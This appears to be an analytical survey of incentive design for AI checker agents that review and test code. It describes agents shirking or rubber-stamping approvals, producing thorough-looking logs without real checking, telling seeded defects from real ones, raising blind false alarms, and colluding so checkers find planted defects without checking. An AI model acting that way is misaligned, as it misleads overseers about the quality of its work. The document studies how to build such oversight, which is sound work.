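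The main reason was that second movers punished free riders. When a first mover contributed little or nothing, many second movers also held back, even though contributing more would have earned them more. Punishment became more common as the students gained experience. In another version of the game, theory predicted that the first mover would make all the contributions and the second would free ride, and the results were close to this. So spite gave some protection against a first mover who contributed too little, but very little stopped a second mover from free riding after the first had contributed. A testing agent trained only on its own reward would have no motive for spite, so Varian's prediction may fit it better than it fit the students.

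Checkers may work harder when a partner can see them slacking, and *Co-location and Incentives* (Winter, 2006) shows when this happens. In its example, two agents have one task each, and the project succeeds only if both tasks do. A task always succeeds with effort and succeeds, say, half the time without it, and effort costs 1. If neither agent can see the other, each needs a reward of 2 for the project's success to make effort worthwhile. If the second agent can see the first, it can choose to work only if the first has worked. Shirking by the first agent then cuts the chance of success from 100% to 25% instead of 50%, so a reward of 1.33 is enough to keep the first agent working.

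This depends on the efforts being complements. When two checkers look for the same defect, their efforts are substitutes, and Gershkov and Winter (2014), in *Formal vs. Informal Monitoring in Teams*, explain why seeing each other's effort then does not deter shirking. An agent with enough reason to work beside a diligent colleague has even more reason to work after seeing that colleague shirk, so the colleague knows that a threat to shirk in return is not credible.

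Other models give similar or worse results for substitutes. Bag and Pepito (2012), in *Peer transparency in teams*, found that letting workers see each other's effort between rounds did not change how hard they worked. Bag and Pepito (2016) showed that this visibility can reduce both individual and total effort when one worker's effort can fully replace another's and each extra bit of work brings less benefit and is harder than the last. Those conditions fit two agents reading the same files fairly well.

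### When only the approval is visible

Many pipelines pass on only a verdict, so an approval looks the same whether the reviewing agent read every file or none. *Two Motives for Verification in Information Cascades* (2025) models a public record that separates "did not investigate" from "investigated and found nothing", whereas an approval merges the two. In the shop, a skimming reviewer approves every change and a diligent one approves 84%. A single approval is therefore slight evidence that the reviewer skimmed.

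When the testing agent can't see the reviewing agent's effort, the reviewing agent loses its advantage from going first, because it can't force the testing agent to take over by showing that it has skimmed. Both pure equilibria of the simultaneous game return. In one, the reviewing agent checks and the testing agent trusts the approval. In the other, the reviewing agent skims and the testing agent, expecting this, checks. A mixed equilibrium also returns, in which the reviewing agent checks 54% of changes, the testing agent checks 47% of those it receives, and 36% of defects escape.

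A log that is occasionally wrong falls between a stamp and full visibility. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that even slight noise destroys the first mover's advantage. If the testing agent is already certain that the reviewing agent checked, it will treat a contrary log entry as an error and skim anyway. The reviewing agent then gains nothing by skimming in the hope that the testing agent will notice and check more carefully. Morgan and Vardy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, reached the same result for cases where looking takes a small effort, which for a language model would be the tokens it uses to read the log. A testing agent that is already sure what the reviewing agent did has no reason to use those tokens.

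This argument covers only equilibria in which nobody randomises. Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens saw no good reason to ignore the others, and they found a mixed equilibrium whose outcome approaches that of full visibility as the noise shrinks. An experiment in Huck and Müller's *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (1998) supported their view. By the fifth round, 19 of 20 first movers were using their advantage when the signal was wrong 1% of the time, and 14 of 20 when it was wrong 10% of the time. A fairly accurate effort log would therefore probably work much like a perfect one, and let the first checker skim. The result doesn't extend to an approval stamp, which carries far less information than Huck and Müller's noisiest signal.

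If the testing agent is good, the number of defects that reach customers is a poor measure of how well the reviewing agent worked. A perfect tester would let no defects through however careless the reviews were, but it would overturn the reviewing agent's approval on 20% of all changes after skimmed reviews and only 4% after diligent ones. *Washed Out by the Crowd?* (2026) proves a more general version of this for reviewers who act in sequence. As later reviewers get better at reaching the truth, the correctness of the final verdict reveals less about the first reviewer's effort, while the first reviewer's agreement with that verdict reveals more, because later reviewers uphold correct reports and overturn mistaken ones.

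The measure fails in the case that worries the shop, where the testing agent skims because the reviewing agent has approved. The testing agent then overturns nothing, so even a reviewing agent that never opened a file has a perfect record of agreement.

### Defects that neither checker can see

All these calculations make the common assumption that the checkers miss defects independently. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), for example, extends its model to several rounds of checking by multiplying the chances of missing an error in each round.

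Suppose instead that 15% of defects are invisible to both checkers, perhaps because the task description is wrong and both agents believe it. Each still finds 80% of all defects, so it must find 94% of the visible ones (0.8 ÷ 0.85). Two diligent checkers then miss all of the invisible defects and 0.3% of the rest, which gives

0.15 + 0.85 × 0.059² = 15.3%

Under independence they missed 4%. Nothing in either agent's own record would warn the shop, because each still has a detection rate of 80%.

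| Defects invisible to both | Escapes with two diligent checkers | Worth of the second check to the shop | Penalty needed for both to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4% | 1.60 | 31 |
| 5% | 7.4% | 1.26 | 40 |
| 10% | 11.1% | 0.89 | 56 |
| 15% | 15.3% | 0.47 | 106 |
| 20% | 20% | 0 | none is enough |

A diligent second check costs 1, so the shop is better off without it once the shared blind spot exceeds about 8.6% of defects. Above that level, the owner should want the second checker to skim. This makes shirking harder to judge from the outside, because an agent that adds little beside a diligent partner may be avoiding wasted effort. In that case, paying it more or penalising it more heavily would be a mistake.

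Shared blind spots also make a mixed equilibrium worse. A check is worth even less when the partner also checks, so each agent checks 40% of the time instead of 47%, and 48% of defects escape instead of 39%.

Blind spots do much less harm if they are different. If the reviewing agent can't see 15% of defects, the testing agent can't see a different 15%, and each still finds 80% overall, only 2% escape both. This is better than independence, because each agent is good at finding the defects the other can't see. It is a good argument for pairing a reader with a tester instead of running two readers, though experiments are needed to show how far the errors of real models overlap. But different blind spots do little to stop shirking, because the second check is worth only 0.36 to the agent that makes it, up from 0.32 under independence, and the effort of making it still counts as 1.

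### Giving each checker its own half

The shop could avoid the overlap by dividing the work. Suppose the reviewing agent looks only for code that does something other than what the shop asked for, and the testing agent looks only for code that fails when it runs. Each category contains half the defects, and checking for it takes half as much effort as a full check.

A diligent check of one remit finds a defect in 8% of changes (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8), which saves the checker 0.8 in penalties at a cost of 0.5. The saving doesn't depend on the other agent, because the other agent never checks that remit.

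| This checker | Other checker checks its half | Other checker skims |
|---|---|---|
| Checks its half | −0.9 | −1.7 |
| Skims | −1.2 | −2.0 |

Checking is better by 0.3 in both columns, so both agents check and there is no other equilibrium. Neither needs to predict what the other will do, and making effort visible changes nothing. But 20% of defects escape because neither agent backs up the other. The shop's total cost per change is 3, the same as when one diligent agent does all the checking, but the agents are now certain not to fall into the mixed equilibrium.

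Dividing the checking between the agents becomes more attractive if specialising improves detection. If each agent found 90% of the defects in its half, the shop's cost would fall to 2 per change. Having both agents diligently check everything lets fewer defects through but costs 2.4. The two arrangements cost the same when each specialised agent finds 86% of the defects in its half.

The arrangement is less attractive if the halves are hard to separate. A reviewing agent has to read most of a file to judge whether it does what the shop asked, and if the effort of covering half the defects is 0.8 instead of 0.5, checking is no longer worthwhile. Some defects may also belong to neither agent. If one in ten does, 28% escape even when both agents are diligent.

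In this example a change has at most one defect, so one agent's work doesn't affect the value of the other's. If changes often had several defects and missing one were as bad as missing three, the agents' work would become complementary, because catching a defect in one half is of little use if a defect in the other half gets through. For this reason, Winter favours teams whose members handle different stages of a job, and visible effort would help in such a team.

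### Deciding which check to run

Two models from 2026 cover where an owner should direct its checks when agents don't act strategically. In both, an agent ordered to check does so properly, so the results show what the shop could achieve if shirking were solved. Both models also show that agreement or a passed test can be a poor reason to stop checking.

In the model by Anand and Singh, a controller chooses one of four options for each work item in a series: no check, the unreliable test runner (cost 0.35), an independent reviewer (0.7), or re-sampling (1.5), which generates the work several times and compares the results. In their main case, 35% of items arrive with an error, and each error that remains costs 10. The runner switches between healthy and degraded states with a probability of 3% per step, so in the long run it is equally likely to be in either. When degraded, it catches only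 a fifth as many errors as when healthy. The controller can't see the runner's state, but it gets a warning signal 90% of the time when the runner is degraded and 2% when healthy.

The best policy is to use the runner until the controller's estimated probability that the runner has degraded reaches about 34.5%, and then switch to re-sampling. This policy leaves errors in 13.7% of items, compared with 18.3% for the best fixed mixture of checks with the same average cost. Neither can go below 8%, because the model includes new errors that no check can catch. The gain disappears if the signal carries no information. It also disappears if a degraded runner keeps 80% of its power, because the runner is then the best choice in both states.

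The controller never uses the independent reviewer, although the reviewer never degrades and costs less than half as much as re-sampling. This follows from the catch rates Anand and Singh chose. Their results imply that the healthy runner catches 75% of incoming errors, the degraded runner 15% and re-sampling 90%. At those rates, the reviewer would have been the better fallback if it had caught more than about 65%, so the finding is not a general argument against reviewers. All the numbers are synthetic, and the setup excludes errors that agents share because they run on the same model.

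In the shop, a silently degraded runner would be dangerous for a checker that relies on passed tests. After a pass from the healthy runner, the chance of a defect is 5.9%, and a further check is worth 0.47 to the agent that makes it. After a pass from the degraded runner, the chance is 17.5% and the check is worth 1.40, enough to justify making it. A reviewing agent that goes second and assumes the tests still work would skim in both cases.

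The other model concerns agreement among many checkers. In *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, Krishnamaneni (2026) considers nine agents that each vote yes or no. The majority decides unless a verifier replaces the verdict. Each agent is normally wrong 20% of the time, but in 10% of cases they all rely on the same bad evidence and are wrong far more often. The verifier is wrong 2% of the time in either situation. Krishnamaneni asks which cases it should check, since it can check only about a quarter of them.

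An obvious rule is to check close votes, here five to four or six to three. Whether it works depends on how misleading the shared evidence is:

| Agents' error rate when evidence is bad | No checks | Check close votes | Check at random | Check where the expected gain is largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11.57% wrong | 7.93% | 9.06% | 7.93% |
| 90% | 11.75% wrong | 9.98% | 9.41% | 6.73% |

At 80%, bad evidence produces lopsided votes exactly as often as good evidence does, but in the wrong direction. A unanimous vote is therefore no sign of trouble, and 10% of unanimous votes are wrong. At 90%, bad evidence produces unanimous votes more often than good evidence does, and 24.28% of them are wrong. The best policy is then to check unanimous votes first, whereas a rule based on disagreement would skip them. The calculation is exact only for these assumed error rates, and an owner would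 need cases with known answers to find out which row their agents resemble.

The verifier can also share the agents' blind spot. If it is always wrong when the evidence is bad, and the agents are wrong 80% of the time in those cases, checking every vote raises the error rate slightly, from 11.57% to 11.80%. The best cut-off Krishnamaneni tried, checking only the five-to-four votes (about 8% of cases), lowered the error rate to 10.39%.

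## Incentive schemes that make checking worthwhile

A second diligent check benefits the organization enough to justify the effort, but the checker who would have to do it gains too little. Incentive schemes try to make the check worthwhile for the checker too. Economists and blockchain designers have proposed several, mostly for employees or competing computers, but most of them let a clever checker earn the reward without doing the work.

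### What a payment can be for a model

A model has no use for money, so the closest equivalent to a payment is a training reward, a number that a developer assigns to each attempt and that training pushes the model to increase. If the developer subtracts 10 from a reviewing agent's reward whenever a defect escapes, training makes the habits that let defects through less common. Once the model is in use, a missed defect has no effect on it unless the developer trains it again.

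A team that buys its models usually can't retrain them, but it can decide which ones get the work. Sending more changes to the agents with the best records raises the average quality of checking because careless agents do less of the checking. This doesn't make any particular agent check more carefully, since an agent with no memory of its record can't respond to it.

The easiest option is to tell the checker in its prompt that missed defects will count against it, whether or not they ever do. This helps only if describing a penalty is enough to change the model's behavior.

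Unlike wages, the points used to reward agents in training cost the developer nothing in themselves, so the developer can use some incentive schemes that would bankrupt an employer.

### Making checkers share the loss

The simplest scheme pays each checker according to whether a defect escapes. *Combinatorial agency* (Babaioff, Feldman and colleagues, 2012) calculates the payments needed when the owner can see the result of a project but not who worked on it. To get an agent to work, the payment for success must be at least the cost of its effort divided by its marginal contribution. The marginal contribution is how much the agent's effort adds to the chance of success, given what the others do.

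If only one checker in the shop is diligent, its work raises the chance that no defect escapes from 80% to 96%, so it needs a reward of 1/0.16 = 6.25. If both are diligent, each one's work raises the chance from 96% to 99.2%, so each needs 1/0.032 = 31.25. In the simultaneous game, one checker started working when the penalty reached 6.25, and both worked when it reached 31.25.

If the shop can pay bonuses but can't impose fines, it pays a lone checker 6.25 on 96% of changes, because most changes had no defect to begin with. The checker therefore receives an average of 6 per change for work that costs 1. Two checkers would receive a combined 62 per change. A first checker is then worth hiring if an escaped defect costs the shop more than 37.5, and a second only if it costs more than 1,750. If the shop could see effort, it would pay 1 per check, and the second checker would be worth hiring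 if an escaped defect cost more than 31.25.

Babaioff and colleagues give an example with the same pattern. Either of two agents can complete a project alone, and each succeeds 75% of the time with effort and 25% without. When effort is hidden, the project value at which the second agent is worth hiring rises from 8 to about 103. The pattern reverses if the project needs both agents to succeed. An agent must then be paid 8 on success if the other doesn't work but only 2.67 if the other does, because their efforts are complements. *Combinatorial Contract Design* (Feldman, 2025) surveys the research that grew out of this model, and mentions delegation to AI as an application and free riding on teammates as an obstacle.

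Fines avoid the expense of bonuses, but the two checkers would have to bear 62.5 between them, more than the whole loss of 50. Bengt Holmström proved in 1982 that teams face this problem in general when their members hide their effort and can choose any amount of it. No rule that divides exactly what the team gains or loses, with nothing left over, can make every member work as hard as would be best for the team. The reason is clearest when checks are divisible. The shop wants checking to continue until a little more effort costs as much as it saves out of the full loss of 50. A checker that bears half the loss stops when a little more effort costs as much as it saves out of 25, which is sooner. Splitting the loss equally lets 12% of defects escape, twice the 6% that the shop would choose. Each checker would stop at the right point only if it bore the whole 50, and the two shares would then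 add up to 100. (If checks are all or nothing, the checkers can divide a large enough loss. At 70 per escaped defect, 35 each is enough.)

*Incentives for Spot Market Labor When Output is Unverifiable* (Bohren and Kravitz, 2013) describes Holmström's remedy, a group penalty that falls on every member whenever the result is bad. The penalties can add up to more than the loss, and someone outside the team has to keep the difference. If the shop charged each checker 50 and kept the money, it would gain 50 from every escaped defect and might come to prefer careless checkers. Training rewards avoid this problem because nobody receives the points a developer deducts.

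The more serious problem for agents is that the training signal is weak. When the tester is diligent, a reviewing agent's work affects the outcome of only 3.2% of changes, so the agent has to learn the value of careful reading from rare events. Some escaped defects also surface months later or never.

Varian suggests putting the whole loss on one agent. When reliability depends on total effort, he shows that the best fine equals the cost that failure imposes on everyone else and falls on the agent that can reduce the chance of failure at the lowest cost, which lawyers call the least-cost avoider. If the testing agent is cheaper and bears the full 50, it does 1.73 checks by itself and 6% of defects escape, which is what the shop wants. The rule assumes that one agent's effort can fully replace the other's, so it fits a reader and a tester with different blind spots less well. Varian also warns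 against paying the fine to the other agent as compensation, because full compensation removes that agent's reason to prevent failures and too much gives it a reason to want them.

He also considers a negligence rule, under which an agent pays for a failure only if its effort fell below a set standard. This rule suits the shop well. Suppose a checker owes 50 for an escaped defect if it skimmed and nothing if it checked diligently. Beside a diligent partner, skimming brings an expected fine of 0.04 × 50 = 2, while checking costs 1, so the checker does better by checking. If both skim and split the fine, each expects to pay 5, so each would have done better by checking. Total fines never exceed the loss, and the shop needs to examine logs only after a defect escapes, which happens in 0.8% of changes when both agents are diligent.

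The weak point of this rule is that the standard of care is hard to verify. A log can show that an agent opened every file, but not whether it thought about the contents. Training under this rule could therefore produce agents that leave thorough logs without checking the work carefully.

### Paying for each defect found

The shop can also pay a bounty for every defect a checker reports. Suppose both agents check the same change without seeing each other's verdict, and each collects the full bounty even if the other reports the same defect. A diligent check finds a defect in 16% of changes, so a bounty of 6.25 covers the cost of the check whatever the partner does. Both agents then check, 4% of defects escape, and the shop pays out an average of 2 per change, which equals the cost of the two checks. If the agents split the bounty when both find the same defect, it must rise to 10.4, but the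 average payout stays at 2.

A testing agent that sees only approved changes needs a much larger bounty. After a diligent review, testing finds a defect in only 3.8% of approved changes, so the bounty has to be 26.25. The testing agent then benefits from careless reviews, because it collects an average of 4.2 per change if the reviewing agent skims, instead of 1.

Bounties also encourage false alarms. With a bounty of 6.25, an agent that objects to every change without reading them collects on the 20% that are defective. It earns an average of 1.25 per change for no effort, while a diligent agent only breaks even. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, finds the same temptation among people who monitor others for a reward. A monitor always accuses if the reward for an accusation exceeds the expected punishment for a groundless one.

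A fine of 1.6 for each objection to a sound change is enough to make blind objections unprofitable. The shop could instead demand evidence, such as a failing test. A testing agent can usually supply that, but it is harder for a reviewing agent who objects that the code doesn't do what the shop asked for.

An incentive scheme also needs a way to decide which reported defects are real, and automated judges are often unreliable. *Veritas* (2026) describes an audit of the official graders for three sets of agent tasks, in which the researchers confirmed each fault by running an example through the grader. In DeepSWE, a set of coding tasks, the graders for 36 of 106 tasks gave full marks to a correct solution with one piece removed. In Agents' Last Exam, the graders for 27 of 82 tasks accepted a wrong answer or rejected a right one. MCP-Atlas uses a language model as its judge, and in 72 of 500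 tasks the judge changed its verdict when given the same input again. With judges like these, agents would sometimes be rewarded for false alarms or fined for correct objections.

### Planting defects

The shop can avoid some of this uncertainty by planting defects itself. Because it knows where each seeded defect is, it can grade each checker separately and needn't wait for a failure. Suppose it plants seeds in 5% of changes and charges a checker 25 for each one it misses. A skimming checker misses them all and loses 0.05 × 25 = 1.25 per change on average. A diligent checker misses a fifth of them and loses 0.25. The difference is 1, exactly the cost of a check, and it is the same whatever the other checker does. Adding these amounts to the payoffs of the simultaneous game gives:

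| This checker | Other checker checks | Other checker skims |
|---|---|---|
| Checks | −1.08 − 0.25 = −1.33 | −1.4 − 0.25 = −1.65 |
| Skims | −0.4 − 1.25 = −1.65 | −2 − 1.25 = −3.25 |

Each agent now does better by checking, whether or not the other does, so both check and 4% of real defects escape. If the shop plants each seed in a spare copy of a change, the extra checking costs the two agents a combined 0.1 or so per change. The second diligent check saves the shop 0.6, so the scheme is still worthwhile as long as seeds take few resources to make and none reaches customers. If review comes before testing, the shop has to plant the testing agent's seeds after the review, because a good reviewer would reject them before the tester saw them.

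Seeds also solve a problem that bounties make worse. As the writing agent improves, a checker has fewer real defects to find and needs a larger bounty for each. The penalty per seed can stay the same:

| Changes with a real defect | Bounty if checkers work blind | Bounty if the second checker sees only approved changes | Penalty per missed seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.25 | 26.25 | 25 |
| 10% | 12.5 | 57.5 | 25 |
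| 5% | 25 | 120 | 25 |
| 3% | 42 | 203 | 25 |

With a constant penalty, seeded defects can also make the agent keep doing the second check when it is no longer worthwhile. The shop would be better off without that check once fewer than about 12% of changes are defective.

Blockchain researchers use the term "verifier's dilemma" for the difficulty of paying people to look for something that rarely happens. A blockchain is a shared record that many computers maintain without a central authority, and it relies on them to check one another's calculations. Luu and co-authors named the dilemma in 2015, after noticing that computers that stop to check long calculations fall behind in the race to add the next entry. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) explains that if a system deters everyone from cheating and checking costs anything, a verifier's best choice is to report success without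 looking. The paper also proves that when verifiers report only success or failure, fixed rewards for the two reports can't solve this. However large the reward for catching a cheat, cheating can become so rare that the expected reward no longer covers the cost of checking.

Truebit, a system that moves long calculations off a blockchain, deals with the dilemma by forcing errors. It occasionally makes the computer doing a calculation submit a wrong answer, and it pays a large prize to whoever catches it. Other designers proposed attention challenges, in which a verifier must respond only if a number derived from the correct answer falls below a threshold. The verifier can't tell whether to respond without doing the calculation. A software shop could use a similar challenge for a fixed test suite whose output is the same every time, but a careful reading of code has no single correct output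 from which to derive a number.

In economics, Rahman's *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012) proposes a similar way to make a monitor do its job when watching takes effort and only the monitor knows what it saw. If the worker never shirks, the monitor can report good behaviour without looking. The employer therefore occasionally and secretly tells the worker to shirk, and pays the monitor only if its report matches the secret instruction. If the stakes are high enough, these instructions can be very rare, so the worker can be made to work as close to always as the employer likes. Strulovici points out that the scheme is open to corruption between the employer and the worker. The corresponding danger in a pipeline is that the writing agent plants the seeded defects and leaves notes the checkers can read, which lets them find those defects without checking anything else.

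Training can also use rare seeds with large penalties. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) studies training in which a grader that is inexpensive to run sets the rewards and a stricter one corrects a random sample. It proves that the average update to the model depends only on the chance of an audit times the size of the correction, as long as the method compares each attempt with its group's average and doesn't rescale the result. A penalty of 25 on 5% of changes therefore has the same average effect as a penalty of 125 on 1%. But the rarer penalty gives a noisier signal, so a developer with a limited number of training runs has a reason to plant more seeds.

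*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) combines several of these ideas in a system for auditing the reasoning of language models. The system cuts a model's reasoning into segments and sends each one to programs, language models or people, who vote on whether it is sound. Voters submit an encrypted commitment and reveal their votes only after everyone has committed, so nobody can copy. This would also stop a reviewing agent and a testing agent from deferring to each other. It doesn't prevent rubber-stamping, which Huang and colleagues recognise as a threat because 70% to 85% of segments are typically correct.

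In an example from Huang and colleagues, an auditor can earn as much by approving everything unread as by reviewing honestly, even before subtracting the cost of the review. A correct vote earns 6, and a wrong vote brings a fine of 8 up to half the time. If the fine applies half the time, an honest auditor who errs on 30% of segments earns 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 0.5 × 8 = 3 per segment. An auditor who approves everything also earns 3 if 70% of segments are correct, and 4.5 if 85% are. Huang and colleagues propose planting obvious, subtle and specialist errors and looking for auditors whose approval rate stays flat as segments get harder. If 85% of the other segments are correct and there is no special penalty for missing a planted error, about 18% of all segments would need planted errors just to bring the earnings from approving everything down to 3. Their reported simulations include malicious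 voters and random guessers but not planted errors.

Seeding works only if the seeds look like real defects. Suppose every seed is a reversed comparison sign, and a quick search that takes 0.1 units of effort finds 80% of seeds but only 10% of real defects. If its partner checks fully, an agent has a payoff of −0.71 from the quick search and −1.33 from a full check. One agent again checks while the other does almost nothing, and 18% of real defects escape even though both agents have excellent records on seeds.

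A language model may notice differences between seeded and real defects that the shop doesn't. Seeds might come in smaller edits than real defects, sit in files that the change had no reason to touch, or come from a public collection that the model saw in training. Real defects from the shop's own history are safer, if the checkers haven't seen those either. Even well-made seeds test only for the kinds of defect that somebody thought to plant, so they can't reveal a shared blind spot that nobody knows about.

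A penalty for missed seeds also tempts a checker to reject every change, since it then misses none. The shop can counter this by including changes it knows are sound and fining the checker for rejecting them. If these make up 5% of changes, a fine of about 27 per rejection makes rejecting everything worse for the checker than checking beside a diligent partner. The sound changes work best when they look suspicious. *VerifierBench* (2026), which tests programs that grade agents' work, mixes near misses with correct solutions that have an unusual form or method, and labels every case before running any grader on it. *Veritas* likewise tested its auditing agent on a grader written to be correct, as well as on one with a planted defect.

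### Paying checkers to agree

If the shop can't tell which changes are defective, it can compare the checkers' answers. Bohren and Kravitz analyse a website that hires temporary workers to look for obscene images. Looking at an image costs a worker $0.02 in time, and 5% of images are obscene. The website can't afford to verify the answers, so it hires a second worker for some of the images and pays only if the two agree.

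A worker who calls every image acceptable without looking will still agree with a careful colleague 95% of the time. Looking raises the chance of agreement by only five percentage points, so the wage has to be 0.02/0.05 = $0.40 per image. With two workers, the website pays $0.80 for something that would cost $0.02 if it could observe effort. Grouping the images into jobs of ten, with no pay unless the worker agrees on every image checked, brings the cost below $0.10, because a worker who guesses on all ten has only a 60% chance of getting them all right.

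In the shop, two diligent agents agree on 93.6% of changes, while an agent that approves everything agrees with a diligent partner on 84%. A bonus of 10.4 for each agreement therefore makes checking worthwhile for an agent whose partner is diligent. But it is also an equilibrium for both agents to approve everything unread, since they then agree on every change. Each earns 10.4 per change this way, compared with 8.75 for each of two diligent agents after the cost of checking.

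Economists have designed better comparisons, called peer prediction, which pay people according to how well their reports predict what others report. Agreeing on a rare answer earns more than agreeing on a common one. *It Takes Two* (2024) examines this approach for the verifier's dilemma and finds that a standard payment formula fails as cheating becomes extremely rare, because the required payments grow without limit. Newer formulas compare answers across many tasks and may work better when one answer is far more common.

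Rewarding agreement is riskier with two copies of one model than with two people, because the copies can misread the same line in the same way and be rewarded for it. Training both copies on such a bonus could even strengthen their shared blind spots, since it rewards any habit that makes their answers match, whether or not that habit finds defects.

### Checking the checkers

The shop could add another agent to check the reviewing agent's work, but the new agent would need checking too. Strulovici models a chain in which each monitor investigates the one before and can accept a bribe to hide what it finds. To prevent bribery, the reward for exposing wrongdoing must be at least as large as the fine the wrongdoer would escape. A reward that large tempts the monitor to invent accusations, so the next monitor must be able to impose a larger fine, which in turn requires a larger reward. The amounts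 grow by at least a fixed factor at each step along the chain. If detection is imperfect and rewards have any upper limit, no monitor investigates honestly.

A shared reward could act like a bribe between software agents, because an agent loses points when it exposes a partner whose failure counts against both. A chain of checkers can end with someone who knows the answer without investigating, such as an owner who planted the defect. It can also end with an agent that reports honestly regardless of reward. Strulovici takes the result as evidence that institutions depend on some people behaving ethically.

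Repeating part of an agent's work can catch some kinds of cheating with little computation. *Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability* (Chong, Ohsaki and Ng, 2025) describes a method that relies on a model producing the same text from the same input when the settings, software and hardware are also the same. Regenerating the last 50 tokens of a 792-token answer took 2.59 seconds, compared with 32.13 seconds for the whole answer. If someone has altered two of an answer's 20 segments, ten validators who each repeat one random segment together have a 65% chance of noticing, or 88% if each repeats two. The method failed when the validator used a different type of graphics processor.

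This kind of replay can reveal that an agent invented a test log or that a cheaper model wrote the review, but it can't detect skimming, because a careless review can be reproduced as exactly as a careful one. For a testing agent, the shop can rerun the reported tests, which shows whether they pass but not whether they would catch a defect.

In a random audit, someone reliable repeats the whole check on a sample of changes. If the shop audits 5% of changes and fines a checker for each real defect it missed, the fine has to be 125 to cover the cost of checking. That is five times the penalty for a missed seed, because every seeded change contains a defect and only one in five ordinary changes does. But checkers can't tell which changes will be audited, because the shop can choose the sample after they have finished checking.

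If an audit can show effort directly, the payment is simpler to calculate. Babaioff and colleagues note that an owner who sees an agent's effort with probability *q* can pay *c*/*q* only when it sees the agent working, where *c* is the agent's cost of effort. If *c* is 1, an owner who audits a tenth of reviews would pay 10 for each diligent one it finds, an average of 1 per diligent review.

The number of audits needed to detect a persistent cheat doesn't grow with the amount of work. *IMMACULATE* (2026) makes this point about companies that sell access to a model and might secretly run a cheaper computation. If a company cheats on 10% of requests, and auditing one of those requests exposes the cheating 1% of the time, about 3,000 audits give a 95% chance of catching it at least once, whether it handles a million requests or a billion. The calculation requires that an audit never accuses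 an honest company. The shop can't meet that requirement when it judges a checker by single misses, because even a diligent checker misses one defect in five, so it has to compare miss rates over many defects. Out of 20 seeded defects, a diligent checker finds 16 on average, and one that skims half its changes finds 8.

*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) tested random audits on language models. A trader and a risk manager, both running on GPT-4.1, negotiated over trades, and the trader supported each proposal with claims that the manager could verify. Under the paper's formula, audits deter false claims if the chance of detection is at least *V*/(*V* + *L*), where *V* is the gain from getting a bad trade approved and *L* is the penalty for being caught (ignoring the small cost of writing the claims). When the manager audited 30% of proposals, only 0.2% of approved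 trades broke the rules. Doubling the gain and halving the penalty raised that rate to 0.4%. Verifying one random claim per audit worked about as well as verifying all four.

Bańka and Chudziak credit the threat of audits, but their numbers don't support this. Deterrence requires a 33% chance of detection with a gain of 1 and a penalty of 2, and a 67% chance with a gain of 2 and a penalty of 1. Auditing 30% of proposals is too little for either, so a trader that followed the formula would have cheated in both cases. Bad approvals also stayed below 1% without any audits. The trader apparently had little tendency to exploit the manager, so the experiment can't show whether audits would restrain an agent that was inclined to.

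People also vary in how they respond to monitoring. In a field experiment that Nagin and colleagues published in 2002, an employer changed how often it monitored its staff. According to a summary by Innovation Growth Lab, a significant share of employees behaved like the rational cheaters of economic theory, but many others didn't respond to the monitoring rate. The difference was related to how well employees thought the employer treated them in general.

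## Experiments and field studies of people who double-check each other

Psychologists use the term social loafing for people's tendency to put less effort into a shared task than into the same task alone. FORRT's *Social Loafing (Ringelmann Effect)*, from a project that teaches reproducible research, says people ease off when they think nobody will recognise or reward their contribution, or when they think the group doesn't need it. In the game between two checkers, a checker skims because they feel unneeded, but a checker who feels unnoticed may skim even when their partner is bad at checking.

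Double-checking gives people both reasons to check less, since two people do the same work and often share the credit or blame. Researchers at the Technical University of Berlin have tested whether people do check less as a result.

### Two people watching the same machine

In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) asked 36 people, nearly all students, to run a simulated chemical plant. Each had to do mental arithmetic to order supplies, open and close valves to change the coolant, and monitor an automatic system that diagnosed the state of the reaction chambers. Cross-checking a diagnosis meant opening two readings, which took time away from the other jobs.

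Some participants worked alone. The researchers told the others that a partner at the next workstation was monitoring the same system and that only the team's performance would count. Partners could not talk or see each other's screens, and neither would find out whether the other had caught an error.

Over 48 minutes and 144 diagnoses, people working alone fully checked 112 on average, and people with a partner each checked 85. Between them, the two partners covered 125, which was not a statistically significant improvement on working alone. With so few pairs, the experiment could easily have missed a real gain. If both partners had worked as hard as people did alone, and had chosen which diagnoses to check independently, they would have covered about 137. Because they checked less, the pairs gained only about half of what a second person could have added.

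The gap grew during the session because people working alone checked slightly more over time and people with a partner checked slightly less, so habituation alone can't explain the difference. The two groups reported similar levels of motivation.

The automation in that experiment never failed, so the results cover effort but not missed failures. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) measured both in two further experiments. Partners who expected only a team evaluation made fewer cross-checks than people working alone and found 25% fewer failures. As a pair, they did no better than one person.

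Reduced effort may not fully explain that last result. If each partner finds a quarter fewer failures than a person working alone, and the partners miss failures independently, the pair should still find more than the lone person unless that person finds more than 89% of all failures. Either people working alone caught nearly everything, or partners tended to miss the same failures, or the experiments were too small to show the pair's advantage.

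A third group also worked in pairs but expected feedback on their own performance afterwards. They checked about as much as people working alone and found about as many failures, and these pairs, unlike the other pairs, had an advantage over people working alone. The feedback was due only after the experiment, so expecting it made the difference, not learning from it. Each person's checks were as dispensable in this group as in the other pairs, because a partner was also checking. This suggests that people in the other pairs had loafed largely because nobody would know who had missed what.

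Individual feedback works like the seeded defects described earlier, and to give it, a company would also have to plant defects or repeat some of the checks.

Conte and Jacobs (1997), in *Redundant systems influences on performance*, found that a redundant system can strengthen or obscure accountability in a routine error-checking task, depending on the system's status.

### Checking after someone else

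When people check in turn, the second person may know how well the first has done. *Lean back or lean in?* (2023) describes an experiment, published by Cymek and Manzey in 2022, in which two people inspected the quality of chemical products one after the other. When the first person made almost no errors, the second checked less and less often and, as a result, missed more of the remaining defects than people who inspected alone.

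The 2023 study replaced the first person with a robot. Its results cover 42 students who searched pictures of circuit boards for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults. The pictures were blurred except for a small square that the student moved with a mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board the student had uncovered and for how long. The 320 boards were divided into four blocks with 24 defects each.

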